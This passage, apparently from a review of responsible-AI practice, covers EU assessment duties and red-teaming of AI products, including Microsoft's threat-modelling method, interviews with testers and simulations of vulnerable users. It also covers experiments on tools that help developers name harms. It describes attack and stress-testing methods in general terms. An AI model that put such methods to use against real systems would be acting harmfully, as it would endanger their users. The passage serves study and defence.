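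The same concern about novel features applies to Microsoft's questionnaire. Microsoft has added quality checks to the automatic routing, and in 2025 it began a programme for emerging technologies, in which its Office of Responsible AI examines new capabilities such as memory before there is a formal policy on them. That programme would be a good place to consider the mood feature, provided this happens before the questionnaire classifies the feature as routine.

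### When the law requires an assessment

Some companies assess harm because they have to. Current and former Meta employees told Allyn and Bond that the company's product privacy reviews became mandatory because of its 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The European Union imposes broader duties on companies, and an internal company announcement said that decisions about products and data in the EU would remain with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. European users may therefore be less affected by the automation of these reviews.

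Three EU laws matter most here. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed some of the Act's duties, as the National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The current dates are:

| Law | Who must assess | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people | May 25, 2018 |
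| Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | August 2023 for the first group |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that make the most capable models | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Developers, and some of the organisations that use the systems | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Developers | August 2, 2028 |

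Without the postponement, the duties for high-risk uses would have begun in August 2026, and those for products a year later.

The GDPR would probably require the company to assess the mood feature before processing any data, because the chatbot would store intimate information about many people, some of it about their health. The company would have to describe the planned processing, explain why it was necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remained, it would have to consult the data protection authority before going ahead, which is a stronger check than a product manager's approval. But lawyers usually write these assessments with personal data in mind, so this one might cover leaks and retention periods thoroughly and hardly mention loneliness.

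The Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing dependence. Once the European Commission designates a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its provider must assess the service's systemic risks every year. The provider must also do so before releasing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing, and the Act's introductory text mentions designs that may stimulate addictive behaviour. A company that added the mood feature to a designated social network would find it hard to avoid this duty. The maker of a separate chatbot app might avoid it by disputing that the app is a platform or a search engine.

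The AI Act's high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the current mood feature. The Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, but defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, which doesn't normally include what people type. If the chatbot inferred moods from users' voices instead, the feature could well count as high-risk from December 2027. This distinction is strange from a user's point of view, because she can become just as dependent on a chatbot that reads her messages as on one that listens to her.

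Legal duties may also give responsible-AI staff more influence inside a company. But they can't ensure that an assessment is good, and a team that sees the document as a legal requirement may do only enough to satisfy a regulator.

### The quality of completed assessments

Outsiders rarely see completed assessments, because companies treat them as confidential. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing a large set of them with what later happened to users. The closest evidence is about related documents.

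*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of model cards on Hugging Face, which found that developers often prioritized training details and neglected environmental impacts and evaluations. If people fill in impact assessments the same way, they will describe the system well but say little about harm. The paper also cites a review of more than 300 AI auditing tools, which found that discovering and communicating harms had received far less attention than measuring technical performance.

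In one experiment, 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public, received either a full impact assessment report or a short card summarising a system's risks, benefits and mitigations. They then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

This suggests that some assessments have little effect because busy people can't find the important parts. The evidence is limited because the researchers designed the card themselves, and writing a good email doesn't guarantee making a good decision. A short card also leaves out more detail, so a reviewer could read "risk: overreliance, mitigation: message cap" without learning that the cap was a guess.

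Outsiders can learn more about impact assessments in a few ways. A public body in New Zealand released Microsoft's assessment template under the country's Official Information Act, so similar requests might produce completed assessments of systems that governments use. The Digital Services Act requires designated platforms to publish reports on their risk assessments, although they can remove confidential information. Researchers could compare reports from a few years ago with the harms that users and journalists have since discovered, and count how many the companies had predicted.

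## How product teams test features by red-teaming

In a red-team exercise, testers try to make a feature go wrong, including in ways the team's impact assessment predicted it might. The assessment of the hypothetical mood feature predicts that a cheerful follow-up message could reach someone in a crisis. To check this, a tester can write to the chatbot as a person in crisis and see what follow-up message it sends.

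### Testing the model and testing the product

A chatbot product combines a model, which takes in text and produces text, with instructions, filters, stored data, an interface and connections to other software. A team that tests only the model can miss problems that appear when these parts work together. For example, the model might reply sensibly whenever a user mentions self-harm, but the scheduling software might pick out a job interview from the same conversation and queue a cheerful message about it. Testing only the model can also raise false alarms, because the product's filters may block an answer that looked dangerous in the test.

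Microsoft's AI Red Team tests both models and the products built on them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 of the team's operations between 2021 and October 2024, covering over 100 products. According to SC Media, 45% of these products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots. The team found that attacks designed for a model may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the ordinary software around a model miss important weaknesses.

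*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most current efforts focus narrowly on technical flaws in models and in general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. This is a particular problem for developers who build products on someone else's model. If they test only the model, they will mostly find flaws that its maker would have to fix, and learn little about the parts they can change themselves.

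### A red-team exercise from scope to retest

The team first decides what to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a possible real-world harm and working backwards to how it might happen, because this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite attack. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for this stage. The team should record which version it is testing, which safeguards are already in place, why it chose this weakness over others, and how much risk it would accept, which is much easier to answer honestly before anyone has seen the results.

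Next, the testers decide whom to imitate. Microsoft's red team describes each threat in five parts, which could look like this for the mood feature:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The chatbot, its memory and the software that schedules messages |
| Actor | A recently bereaved user who isn't trying to break anything |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Several conversations in which the user mentions both the death and a coming interview |
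| Weakness | The memory stores the interview but not the bereavement |
| Impact | A cheerful message makes the user feel worse |

Red teams can test a product as a scammer or an ordinary user would. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* also warns that harmless use can produce harmful outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

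The testers then probe the chatbot by holding conversations with it, varying the wording and following up on anything odd. Microsoft's team uses PyRIT, its own free software, to generate variations, run them in bulk and score the answers. But the team found that simple methods devised by hand often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, or better.

When a probe produces a bad output, testers have to judge how bad it is. A language model can do this for simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but Microsoft's team found models less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and relied on experts there. A psychologist might need to judge the mood feature's messages. Testers also have to estimate how often the failure would happen. Many report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a failure, but *Comparison requires valid measurement*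 (2026) questions comparisons between such rates. For example, if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, testers who try once per goal will report about 5%, while testers who try ten times per goal and count any success will report about 40% for the same product.

The report should include the full conversation, the product version and the settings so that someone else can reproduce the failure. Feffer and colleagues add that it should name any significant risks the testers knowingly left out.

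At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product team is responsible for fixing them. In this case, the product team might hold back all messages to a user for a week after they mention a death. This fix could also cause harm, because some bereaved users would have welcomed a message.

Finally, the testers repeat the original conversation and variations on it many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same words. Suppose the wrong message still goes out in 5% of these conversations. A tester who runs 20 of them has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and needs 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the tester needs nearly 3,000 runs, which is a good reason to automate retesting. According to IT Brief UK, Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes RAMPART, a tool that turns red-team findings into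 repeatable tests.

One round of red-teaming is rarely enough, because a fix can introduce a new problem. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and fixing, which it calls break-fix cycles. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the work ever to be complete, and aim only to make a product hard to attack. That may deter scammers, but it does little to protect a lonely user, who isn't attacking the product.

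### Distressed users and biased pictures

Two of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe involve ordinary users. In one, testers played people in distress in long conversations with a chatbot, including someone who had lost a loved one, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who intended to self-harm. At the time, the red team was writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines would describe realistic scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity.

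This is close to what the mood feature needs. But Microsoft didn't publish how the chatbot replied or whether anyone changed it, so the case shows little more than that the team looked for this harm.

The other case concerned gender bias in an image generator. Testers asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. They needed this many because a single picture of a male boss is no evidence of bias. If the generator chose each gender half the time, about 18 to 32 of the 50 bosses would usually be male, so 45 male bosses would be strong evidence of bias but 30 would not.

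Testers can count how many of the bosses in a set of generated pictures are women, but they may disagree about what the share should be. One reviewer may want half, while another may want the pictures to match the actual workforce. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harms like this bias are more subjective than security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and grade. A product manager who wants to keep the launch date will find it easier to dispute a result about bias than one about stolen data.

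### Testers and fixers

A company can follow this whole procedure and still change the product very little. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Most worked for technology companies, as employees or outside contractors, and five were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. Their products included a social media bot, a shopping service, school software and a psychological therapy chatbot.

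Security specialists traditionally separate the red team, which attacks, from the blue team, which defends and repairs. Some interviewees did both jobs. This probably saves time, but one interviewee thought that testers who know how their colleagues built a system become predictable and look for weaknesses where defences already exist. Thompson saw a similar conflict between knowledge and independence for the overseers he proposed.

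Where the teams were separate, the testers often had less power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

Timing was part of the problem. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it began just before release. Serious flaws are harder to fix that late. In a test of weather-prediction software, testers found they could fabricate disaster warnings and pause the sensors. The leaders first thought the fake warnings might make good promotional material, then became furious and ordered the testers to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders had no way to fix it. This is Collingridge's dilemma within a single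 project, since evidence of the flaw arrived when the design was hardest to change.

Other obstacles limited what testers looked for. One expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot use them. At a social media company, four testers each monitored one part of a keyword list. A cheerful message to a bereaved user would pass this kind of check because it contains no forbidden words. An engineer at a shopping company said the company didn't want to be the least compliant with safety rules, but would "aim to be the second least" so that regulators would leave it alone.

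Few of the testers used research on actual users. When Ren and colleagues asked who they were protecting, the testers gave vague answers, such as teenagers or the platform's customers. One exception was the team behind the therapy chatbot, which arranged for a human counsellor to step in when people testing it showed signs of distress.

The interviews show that a red team can find a serious flaw and have no power to get it fixed. They can't establish how common the reported problems are, especially outside China. The participants were few, young and recruited partly through personal contacts, and China's content rules may explain much of the reliance on keyword lists.

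### Testing with help from AI

Software could partly make up for the shortage of testers. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues describe a system they built in which AI agents suggest test messages, flag possible failures and draft reports, while a person makes the final decisions. The researchers, several of whom work at eBay, tried the system on a prototype shopping assistant.

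In the main study, 71 students, most of them new to red-teaming, spent 12 minutes looking for failures with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it. About half had the help first. On average, 14.2% of a student's attempts succeeded with help, compared with 4.0% without it. The students also tried a wider range of approaches with help. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse and 35 found no failures either way.

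These figures should be read with some care because the students judged whether an attempt had succeeded, and the agents influenced their judgment. The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges. In 96% of the flagged exchanges, the student recorded the same type of failure as the agent. Students also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One said that with the AI's help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

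The success counts and severity ratings are also hard to reconcile. The students counted only 51 of the assisted exchanges as successful attacks but rated 133 as high or critical in severity, so at least 82 received a serious rating without counting as a success. The students may have been rating how bad a failure would have been, or they may have accepted the agent's rating. A manager who read only the severity ratings would think the product was in much worse shape than the success rate suggests. Experts could judge the exchanges again without knowing which were assisted, which would show how much of the improvement was real.

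Park and colleagues then gave the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online shopping. All four first wanted an overview of what had failed, but they set priorities differently. One began with severity, another with the most common type of failure, and a third with privacy, fairness and policy problems, which her team would escalate however rare they were. One asked whether the failures came from the model or from a missing moderation filter, since the answer determines what a team should fix.

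The practitioners also wanted to replay successful attacks after someone changed the product, to see whether it had improved or got worse between versions. They wanted to check the AI agents themselves too, for example for out-of-date attack suggestions. One said that the job was becoming to "manage the red teaming agents". Teams that rely on these agents could mistake a fall in failures for an improvement in the product when the agents have become worse at finding them.

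### Reassurance and protection

Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and policymakers treat red-teaming as an answer to almost any worry about AI, and that this "verges on security theater", meaning a visible precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) develops the idea, arguing that announcing a red-team exercise lets a company acknowledge public concern and show that it is already doing something.

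Some of the evidence comes from six public red-teaming exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at a hacking conference. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. The developers proposed or made changes but often gave few details, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the changes had dealt with the problems.

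The exercises may also have missed more complicated risks, because some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Feffer and colleagues add that conflicts of interest may keep internal testers from ever recommending that a release be stopped, while external testers may recommend it but can't enforce it.

However, in all six cases red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The absence of cancelled releases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer who can fix a problem has no reason to cancel the launch. In another of Microsoft's case studies, testers found that an AI video service used an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Microsoft also says it red-teamed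 realistic attacks on Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on websites, and added several layers of protection before previewing it.

Red-teaming can protect users from particular failures if someone fixes them. But the criticism is right that testing by a red team doesn't show that a product is safe, though companies may be tempted to claim it does. For example, a team that spent a month trying to steal data from the mood feature would have learned almost nothing about whether the feature makes people lonely.

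### Harms that build over weeks

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 red-teaming practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Nineteen focused on single exchanges, where the tester sends one message and judges one reply. The practitioners interviewed design and reuse collections of test prompts, so they may not represent people who test finished products. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming.

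Reported harms often follow much longer use than the students' 12 minutes. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 real-world reports and finds that the median duration of chatbot use was 12 months. Such reports can't show how common the harm is or prove that the chatbot caused it.

Adding more short sessions wouldn't close this gap, partly because each reply can look fine by itself. An anxious user asks for reassurance, gets it, feels better and asks again an hour later. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users and found that risk typically accumulated over several turns, as supportive replies reinforced the user's underlying problem. It also warns that making a chatbot more empathetic to stop it from enabling harm could increase emotional dependence.

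Red-teaming can also miss harms that develop as a product gradually changes its user. A red-teamer can pretend to be lonely for an afternoon, but she can't find out whether months of talking to the chatbot would have led her to replace her friends with it. A/B tests can miss the same harm if they end before it develops.

Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, tried to simulate longer use. They built simulated users from 22 people's donated chat histories, each covering at least six months, and varied each user's tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 versions. A language model played the user through 60 sessions with an assistant that remembered earlier conversations. In most of the 14,256 simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In some of these, the user later brought it up again.

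Three mental health professionals helped define when advice suits a person's stage of recovery. Advice that came too early, such as pressing someone to make long-term plans while they were still struggling, made up 7.4% of the advice in conversations about a crisis, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches with the same user.

The assistant did something the professionals considered clearly unhelpful in only about 2% of sessions, but its omissions were a bigger problem. Even when users returned to the subject of their crisis, it left out expected support in 67% of sessions about anxiety, 38% about self-harm and 31% about suicidal thoughts. Most often it failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps. Someone searching single replies for dangerous statements would have missed most of these omissions, because the replies themselves contained nothing wrong.

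Reviewers judged 88% of the simulated users' messages to be true to the person described, about the same share as for messages the real people had written. The researchers scripted how each user recovered, so the simulation can show that an assistant gave badly timed advice, but not that the advice slowed anyone's recovery. They also tested only one assistant, which they had assembled themselves, so the percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots.

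For the mood feature, a simulation like this would be most useful for finding design faults. Testers could script a user who sees friends less each week and answers the chatbot more often, then simulate three months of use overnight. This would show whether the scheduling software sends more messages as the user withdraws. If it does, the team could fix it before launch without simulating loneliness accurately. The team would still have to follow real people to learn whether the remaining messages make them more dependent.

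### How many failures get fixed

Microsoft's red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT. That figure doesn't show how many failures the testers found, or how many the product teams fixed before launch. Of the five case studies in Microsoft's account of red-teaming 100 products, only the one about a video service describes a repair, which fixed a conventional security flaw with a known remedy.

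Even a count of failures would be hard to interpret. Two companies could each report 200 failures, but one might have fixed 190 and delayed its launch to deal with the rest, while the other fixed the 20 easiest and accepted the remaining 180. A company could also report more failures than it did last year because its product got worse or because it hired better testers. Some concerns never become countable failures, such as the unease some testers felt about a GPT-4o update before OpenAI released it and later withdrew it.

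To judge whether red-teaming changed a product, an outsider would need to know how many failures of each severity the testers found, how many the company fixed before launch, how many it knowingly accepted, and whether the fixes passed a retest. A company that turns its findings into repeatable tests would already have much of this information and could publish the totals without describing the attacks.

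## Experiments on tools that help developers identify harms

Unlike interviews and surveys, experiments can show whether a tool changes what developers do. Researchers randomly choose which developers get the tool, give the others an older tool or nothing, and compare the results. Most of these experiments last about an hour, so participants usually list harms or make hypothetical decisions. Only one of the experiments below examined something engineers had built.

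### Reading a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether developers can be influenced simply by telling them what their profession expects. The study used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. It asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

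Everyone then considered 11 situations and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most came from questions programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests than on the road.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. But all participants had read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code added to that message. It could also have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the code would have had to change the decisions of roughly 27% of them for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In one situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular action, compared with 50% of those who didn't,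 but even this gap was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

The answers also show only what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues had first tried interviewing participants about their own ethical decisions, but found that participants might not remember those decisions or feel comfortable discussing them.

One accidental finding was more promising. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none said they would write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the story were significantly more willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide differently if they see how their work resembles a case from the news. However, the researchers did not randomly choose which students knew the story, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway.

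### Showing harms while a developer writes a prompt

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows developers possible harms while they prototype AI products by writing instructions for a language model. If someone writes instructions for a translator, for example, the tool displays a warning symbol. Clicking on it brings up news about related incidents and a list of possible uses and harms generated by a language model. The developer can then open and edit a tree that branches from uses to the people affected and the harms they might suffer. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree.

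Prototypes are easy to change, so prototyping is a good time to think about harm, but few developers seem to do so without being asked. In an early design study with 10 Google employees, none of the six without responsible-AI expertise said they usually considered harms while writing prompts.

Wang and colleagues then tested the tool on 42 Google employees in three groups of 14. One group used Farsight, one used Farsight Lite, and one used a document that combined Microsoft's existing guidance with a list of harm types. Participants first spent up to 10 minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then used their assigned tool to list harms from a system that detects toxic text. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

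Farsight users named an average of 2.42 more harms in the last exercise than in the first, and Farsight Lite users named 3.00 more, while the group with the document named 0.14 fewer. People therefore seem to have learned something from Farsight that they could use without it, at least a few minutes later.

The average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change significantly, but the extra harms can still be useful. If a developer's list grows from four harms to seven and the average severity stays the same, it probably contains more serious harms as well as more trivial ones.

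But the ratings were too unreliable to settle the question. Seven people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the harms without knowing which tool had produced them. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, three people rated how likely it was that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation, and on a four-point scale they gave it a 1, a 3 and a 4. Product teams that rank harms by such scores may have the same problem without noticing.

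Participants also changed where they started when looking for harms. At first, most started from ways the feature could fail. After using any of the three tools, more of them started from who would use the feature and in what situation. Farsight did the most to make participants consider people who don't use the product, knock-on harms, and harms from a feature that works as intended. A developer of the hypothetical mood feature who starts from failures will probably list wrongly recorded moods, while one who starts from a lonely user is more likely to think of dependence.

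Users complained that Farsight didn't tell them what to do about the harms. One felt anxious about misuse she couldn't prevent, and another warned that people have "an empathy quota" that might be better used elsewhere. Developers may learn to ignore warnings they can rarely act on, as hospital staff do with alarms.

Some participants thought of mitigations anyway, such as letting people appeal when the toxic-text system removed their posts. But the researchers had chosen the features, so no participant had a product of their own to change.

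### Vivid stories about a developer's own project

People who volunteer to test a responsible-AI tool may already be champions of responsible AI. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, wanted to reach non-champions after watching data scientists at one company largely ignore its responsible-AI forms. They suspected that these data scientists had heard so much about biased hiring and policing systems that they no longer thought such problems had anything to do with them.

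One approach to helping developers identify harms is the "sticky story", named after *Made to Stick*, a book about why people remember some ideas. A sticky story should be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the developer's project, and a set of them should be diverse. In one, an AI system that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

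The developer describes a project, and a language model lists people the project might affect, including unlikely ones. The model writes a story for each combination of person and type of harm, then rewrites the stories to make them less predictable. Software picks out the most unusual ones, and the model adds detail to them and chooses the two with the most serious harms. For comparison, Nahar and colleagues produced ordinary stories by asking the same model for them in a single step.

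For the mood feature, an ordinary story might say that some users could rely too heavily on the chatbot and neglect their relationships. A sticky story might describe a widower who stops going to his Thursday card game because the chatbot usually messages him around then. His friends assume he wants to be left alone, and by spring nobody rings him. This version is harder to skim and gives the team something specific to check, the timing of the messages.

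Sticky stories also have drawbacks. A language model judged 120 stories of each kind and rated 78% of the sticky ones surprising, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones. But it rated 89% of the sticky stories relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. Some sticky stories were too dramatic to be relatable. And because the system selects for severity, a team can't tell from the stories which harms are likely.

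#### The experiment

Nahar and colleagues advertised a study about evaluating machine learning, without emphasising ethics. They received 291 responses and screened out people who expressed a strong interest in responsible AI. They could analyse sessions from 29 practitioners, five of whom they later classed as champions.

Each participant answered two of the fairness questions from Microsoft's 2022 template, on unfair allocation and on stereotyping, about their own project, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers randomised the order of the questions. Nobody saw any stories during the first question. For the second, participants saw either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones of similar length, again at random. These are the averages:

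| Group | Question | Minutes spent | Harms named | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | First, without stories | 7.5 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary stories | Second, with stories | 8.3 | 1.31 | 0.31 new |
| Sticky stories | First, without stories | 5.4 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| Sticky stories | Second, with stories | 16.6 | 2.31 | 1.38 new |

A category counted as new if the person had not used it in answering the first question. The averages are consistent with groups of 13 and 16 people, so readers of ordinary stories found about four new categories in total, and readers of sticky stories found about 22.

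The stories can't be credited with the whole increase from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes, because the question without stories always came first. By the second question, people had practised the task and might have become more interested in it or more tired. Comparing the two groups on the second question is fairer, since both had already answered one. Readers of sticky stories spent twice as long on it as the other group (16.6 minutes against 8.3). The difference remained highly significant after the researchers adjusted for each person's time on the first question, experience and attitudes.

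The groups already differed before anyone saw a story, presumably by chance. The sticky-story group had named fewer harm categories, which left it more to find. Across both questions, its members named about 2.2 categories each (0.81 + 1.38), while the others named about 1.5 (1.23 + 0.31). That is still a useful improvement, but much smaller than the gap between 1.38 and 0.31.

It is also unclear how much of the extra time was useful thought. People take longer when they are confused, and a vivid story gives them more to talk about when they are thinking aloud. Participants could also request more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five. The stories may have supplied some of the new categories, since someone who has just read about stereotyping can easily list it as a harm. However, the researchers saw participants try to copy stories directly into their answers only in the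 ordinary-story group.

One participant, who worked on generating computer code, began by saying that the societal harms in this area were very low, and spent two minutes on the first question without naming any. The participant at first found the sticky stories "very implausible", but then agreed that a model could fit English too closely and work less well for code written in other languages. The participant had previously thought of such problems as "just tool issues". So this developer had some awareness of the problem but didn't think it belonged on a responsible-AI form.

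Among the five champions, the type of story made no obvious difference. This fits the idea that they were already motivated, but five people are too few to show it.

The current tool might not help much with dependence. It starts from a fixed list of harm types, mostly about fairness, such as unequal access to opportunities and the erasure of minorities. Someone would have to add dependence to the list before the tool would reliably write about the widower.

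#### Two months later

Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 of the participants two months after their sessions to ask what they had done since. Nine replied, and all six of those who had read sticky stories reported changes. One had recruited more diverse people for data collection, another had added safety checks on training data, and others had brought in expert review or stricter labelling. One said their team had described its safeguards in its terms and conditions.

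The three who had read ordinary stories reported less. One vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, and another had changed nothing. The third had not acted either, but had shared insights from the study with their organisation's responsible-AI team.

These replies are the study's only evidence about real products, and they are weak. People who had done something had more reason to reply, and nobody checked what they said. A team might make some of the changes, such as stricter labelling, anyway to improve accuracy. Updating the terms and conditions may protect the company more than its users.

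The stories might also work less well with repeated use, because they depend on surprise. Each participant had only one session, with a researcher present. Developers who receive two alarming stories before every launch may start skimming them, as they apparently already do with news about biased algorithms.

### Risk reports and the decisions people make with them

Developers who build on existing models often have to choose between several. Each model is supposed to come with a model card that describes its risks. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that only 14% mentioned risks. In 96% of those, the risk text was copied from other cards.

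RiskRAG drafts the missing section. It combines risks listed for similar models with harms from real incidents, and uses a language model to turn these into short descriptions, each linked to a use of the model being documented and a suggested mitigation. This at least addresses the complaint from Farsight's users.

In a preliminary study, 74% of 50 developers preferred a RiskRAG report to an existing model card. In the main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company, either to describe photographs or to subtitle broadcasts. They then read about a past failure, saw a risk report for each model, and could change their choice. Each participant did this twice, once with ordinary model cards and once with RiskRAG reports.

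Developers who used RiskRAG named more risks and mitigations, and three of the paper's authors scored their explanations of their decisions higher. This result is useful, although RiskRAG's reports had given the developers those risks and mitigations.

The effect on their decisions was much smaller. With RiskRAG, 82% of developers changed their choice of model, compared with 76% with ordinary cards, a difference of about two people out of 38. Switching may have been common in both cases because everyone had just read about a real failure, such as a system that labelled a Black couple as "gorillas".

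Rao and colleagues say that RiskRAG encouraged more careful decisions, partly because developers became less confident after reading its reports. But developers also became less confident after reading ordinary model cards, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The researchers deliberately chose models of similar quality, so the experiment can't show whether anyone switched to a safer one.

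Bogucka and colleagues' test of the Impact Assessment Card has similar limits. People used either the card or a full report to write emails about hypothetical systems, such as a supermarket checkout that recognises faces. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document each writer had used, scored the emails out of 5. Developers averaged 3.53 with the card and 2.17 with the report, and finished in about six minutes with the card instead of nearly eight.

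That is a large improvement for such a simple change, although only 58% of developers preferred the card. The scoring rewarded emails that discussed risks and mitigations and made a clear recommendation, so the card may have helped by putting the required material in one place. But someone else had already identified the harms, and the study did not measure whether the card changed which systems people recommended or rejected. For the mood feature, a card might help a reviewer explain why the weekly cap matters, but only if the assessment had already mentioned dependence.

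### Measuring what engineers build

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) measured bias in working programs. The researchers had roughly 400 engineers build systems that predict people's maths scores from the kind of information on a job application. The engineers then used these systems to predict scores for 20,000 people who were not in their training data. About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

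The researchers already knew everyone's actual score from an international survey of adult skills, so they could check the predictions. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants identical except for gender, to see whether gender changed the result.

They randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions:

- A biased sample of training data. According to a short abstract, also called *Biased Programmers?* (2020), it contained people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.
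- A representative sample.
- The biased sample, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The biased sample, with the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for this kind of sample.

Better data reduced bias in the predictions, and the researchers concluded that biased data was the main cause of that bias. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers' effort. Engineers with better data worked more hours and responded more strongly to rewards for good performance, probably because an extra hour of work achieved more.

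The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. A program is biased against women if it consistently predicts their scores 10 points too low, whereas errors of 10 points too high for some women and 10 too low for others are variance and cancel out on average. The reminder seems to have made engineers more careful without doing much to reduce the bias it described.

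Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Farsight's users wanted advice about mitigations, but this result suggests that many developers would not use such advice, even when it is short and they have a concrete problem to solve.

Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who did well on a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers. But two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men's programs. A team of men and women may therefore help because its members make different mistakes, even if none of them is especially alert to bias.

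A company that applied these results to the mood feature might do less to remind engineers about dependence and more to give them better materials. For example, it could regularly survey users about how often they see friends, or supply a messaging component with a built-in weekly limit. The limit would then stay in place unless an engineer made the effort to remove it.

The results may not extend this far. The researchers could measure bias precisely because a maths score has a right answer, but nobody has an equally good measure of dependence. The engineers were also doing an assignment, with no launch date and no pressure from a product manager to bring users back.

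Still, the experiment shows why the choice of what to measure matters. McNamara and colleagues asked people what they would decide. If Cowgill and colleagues had done the same and only asked engineers whether they would follow a guide to reducing bias, most would probably have said yes.

### How far each experiment reaches

The experiments mostly stop at the second or third of the five steps from concern to a better outcome for users.

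| Experiment | What it measured | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|
| ACM code of ethics | Choices in imagined situations | 1. Caring, as far as stated intentions reveal it |
| Farsight | Harms named without help | 2. Naming a harm |
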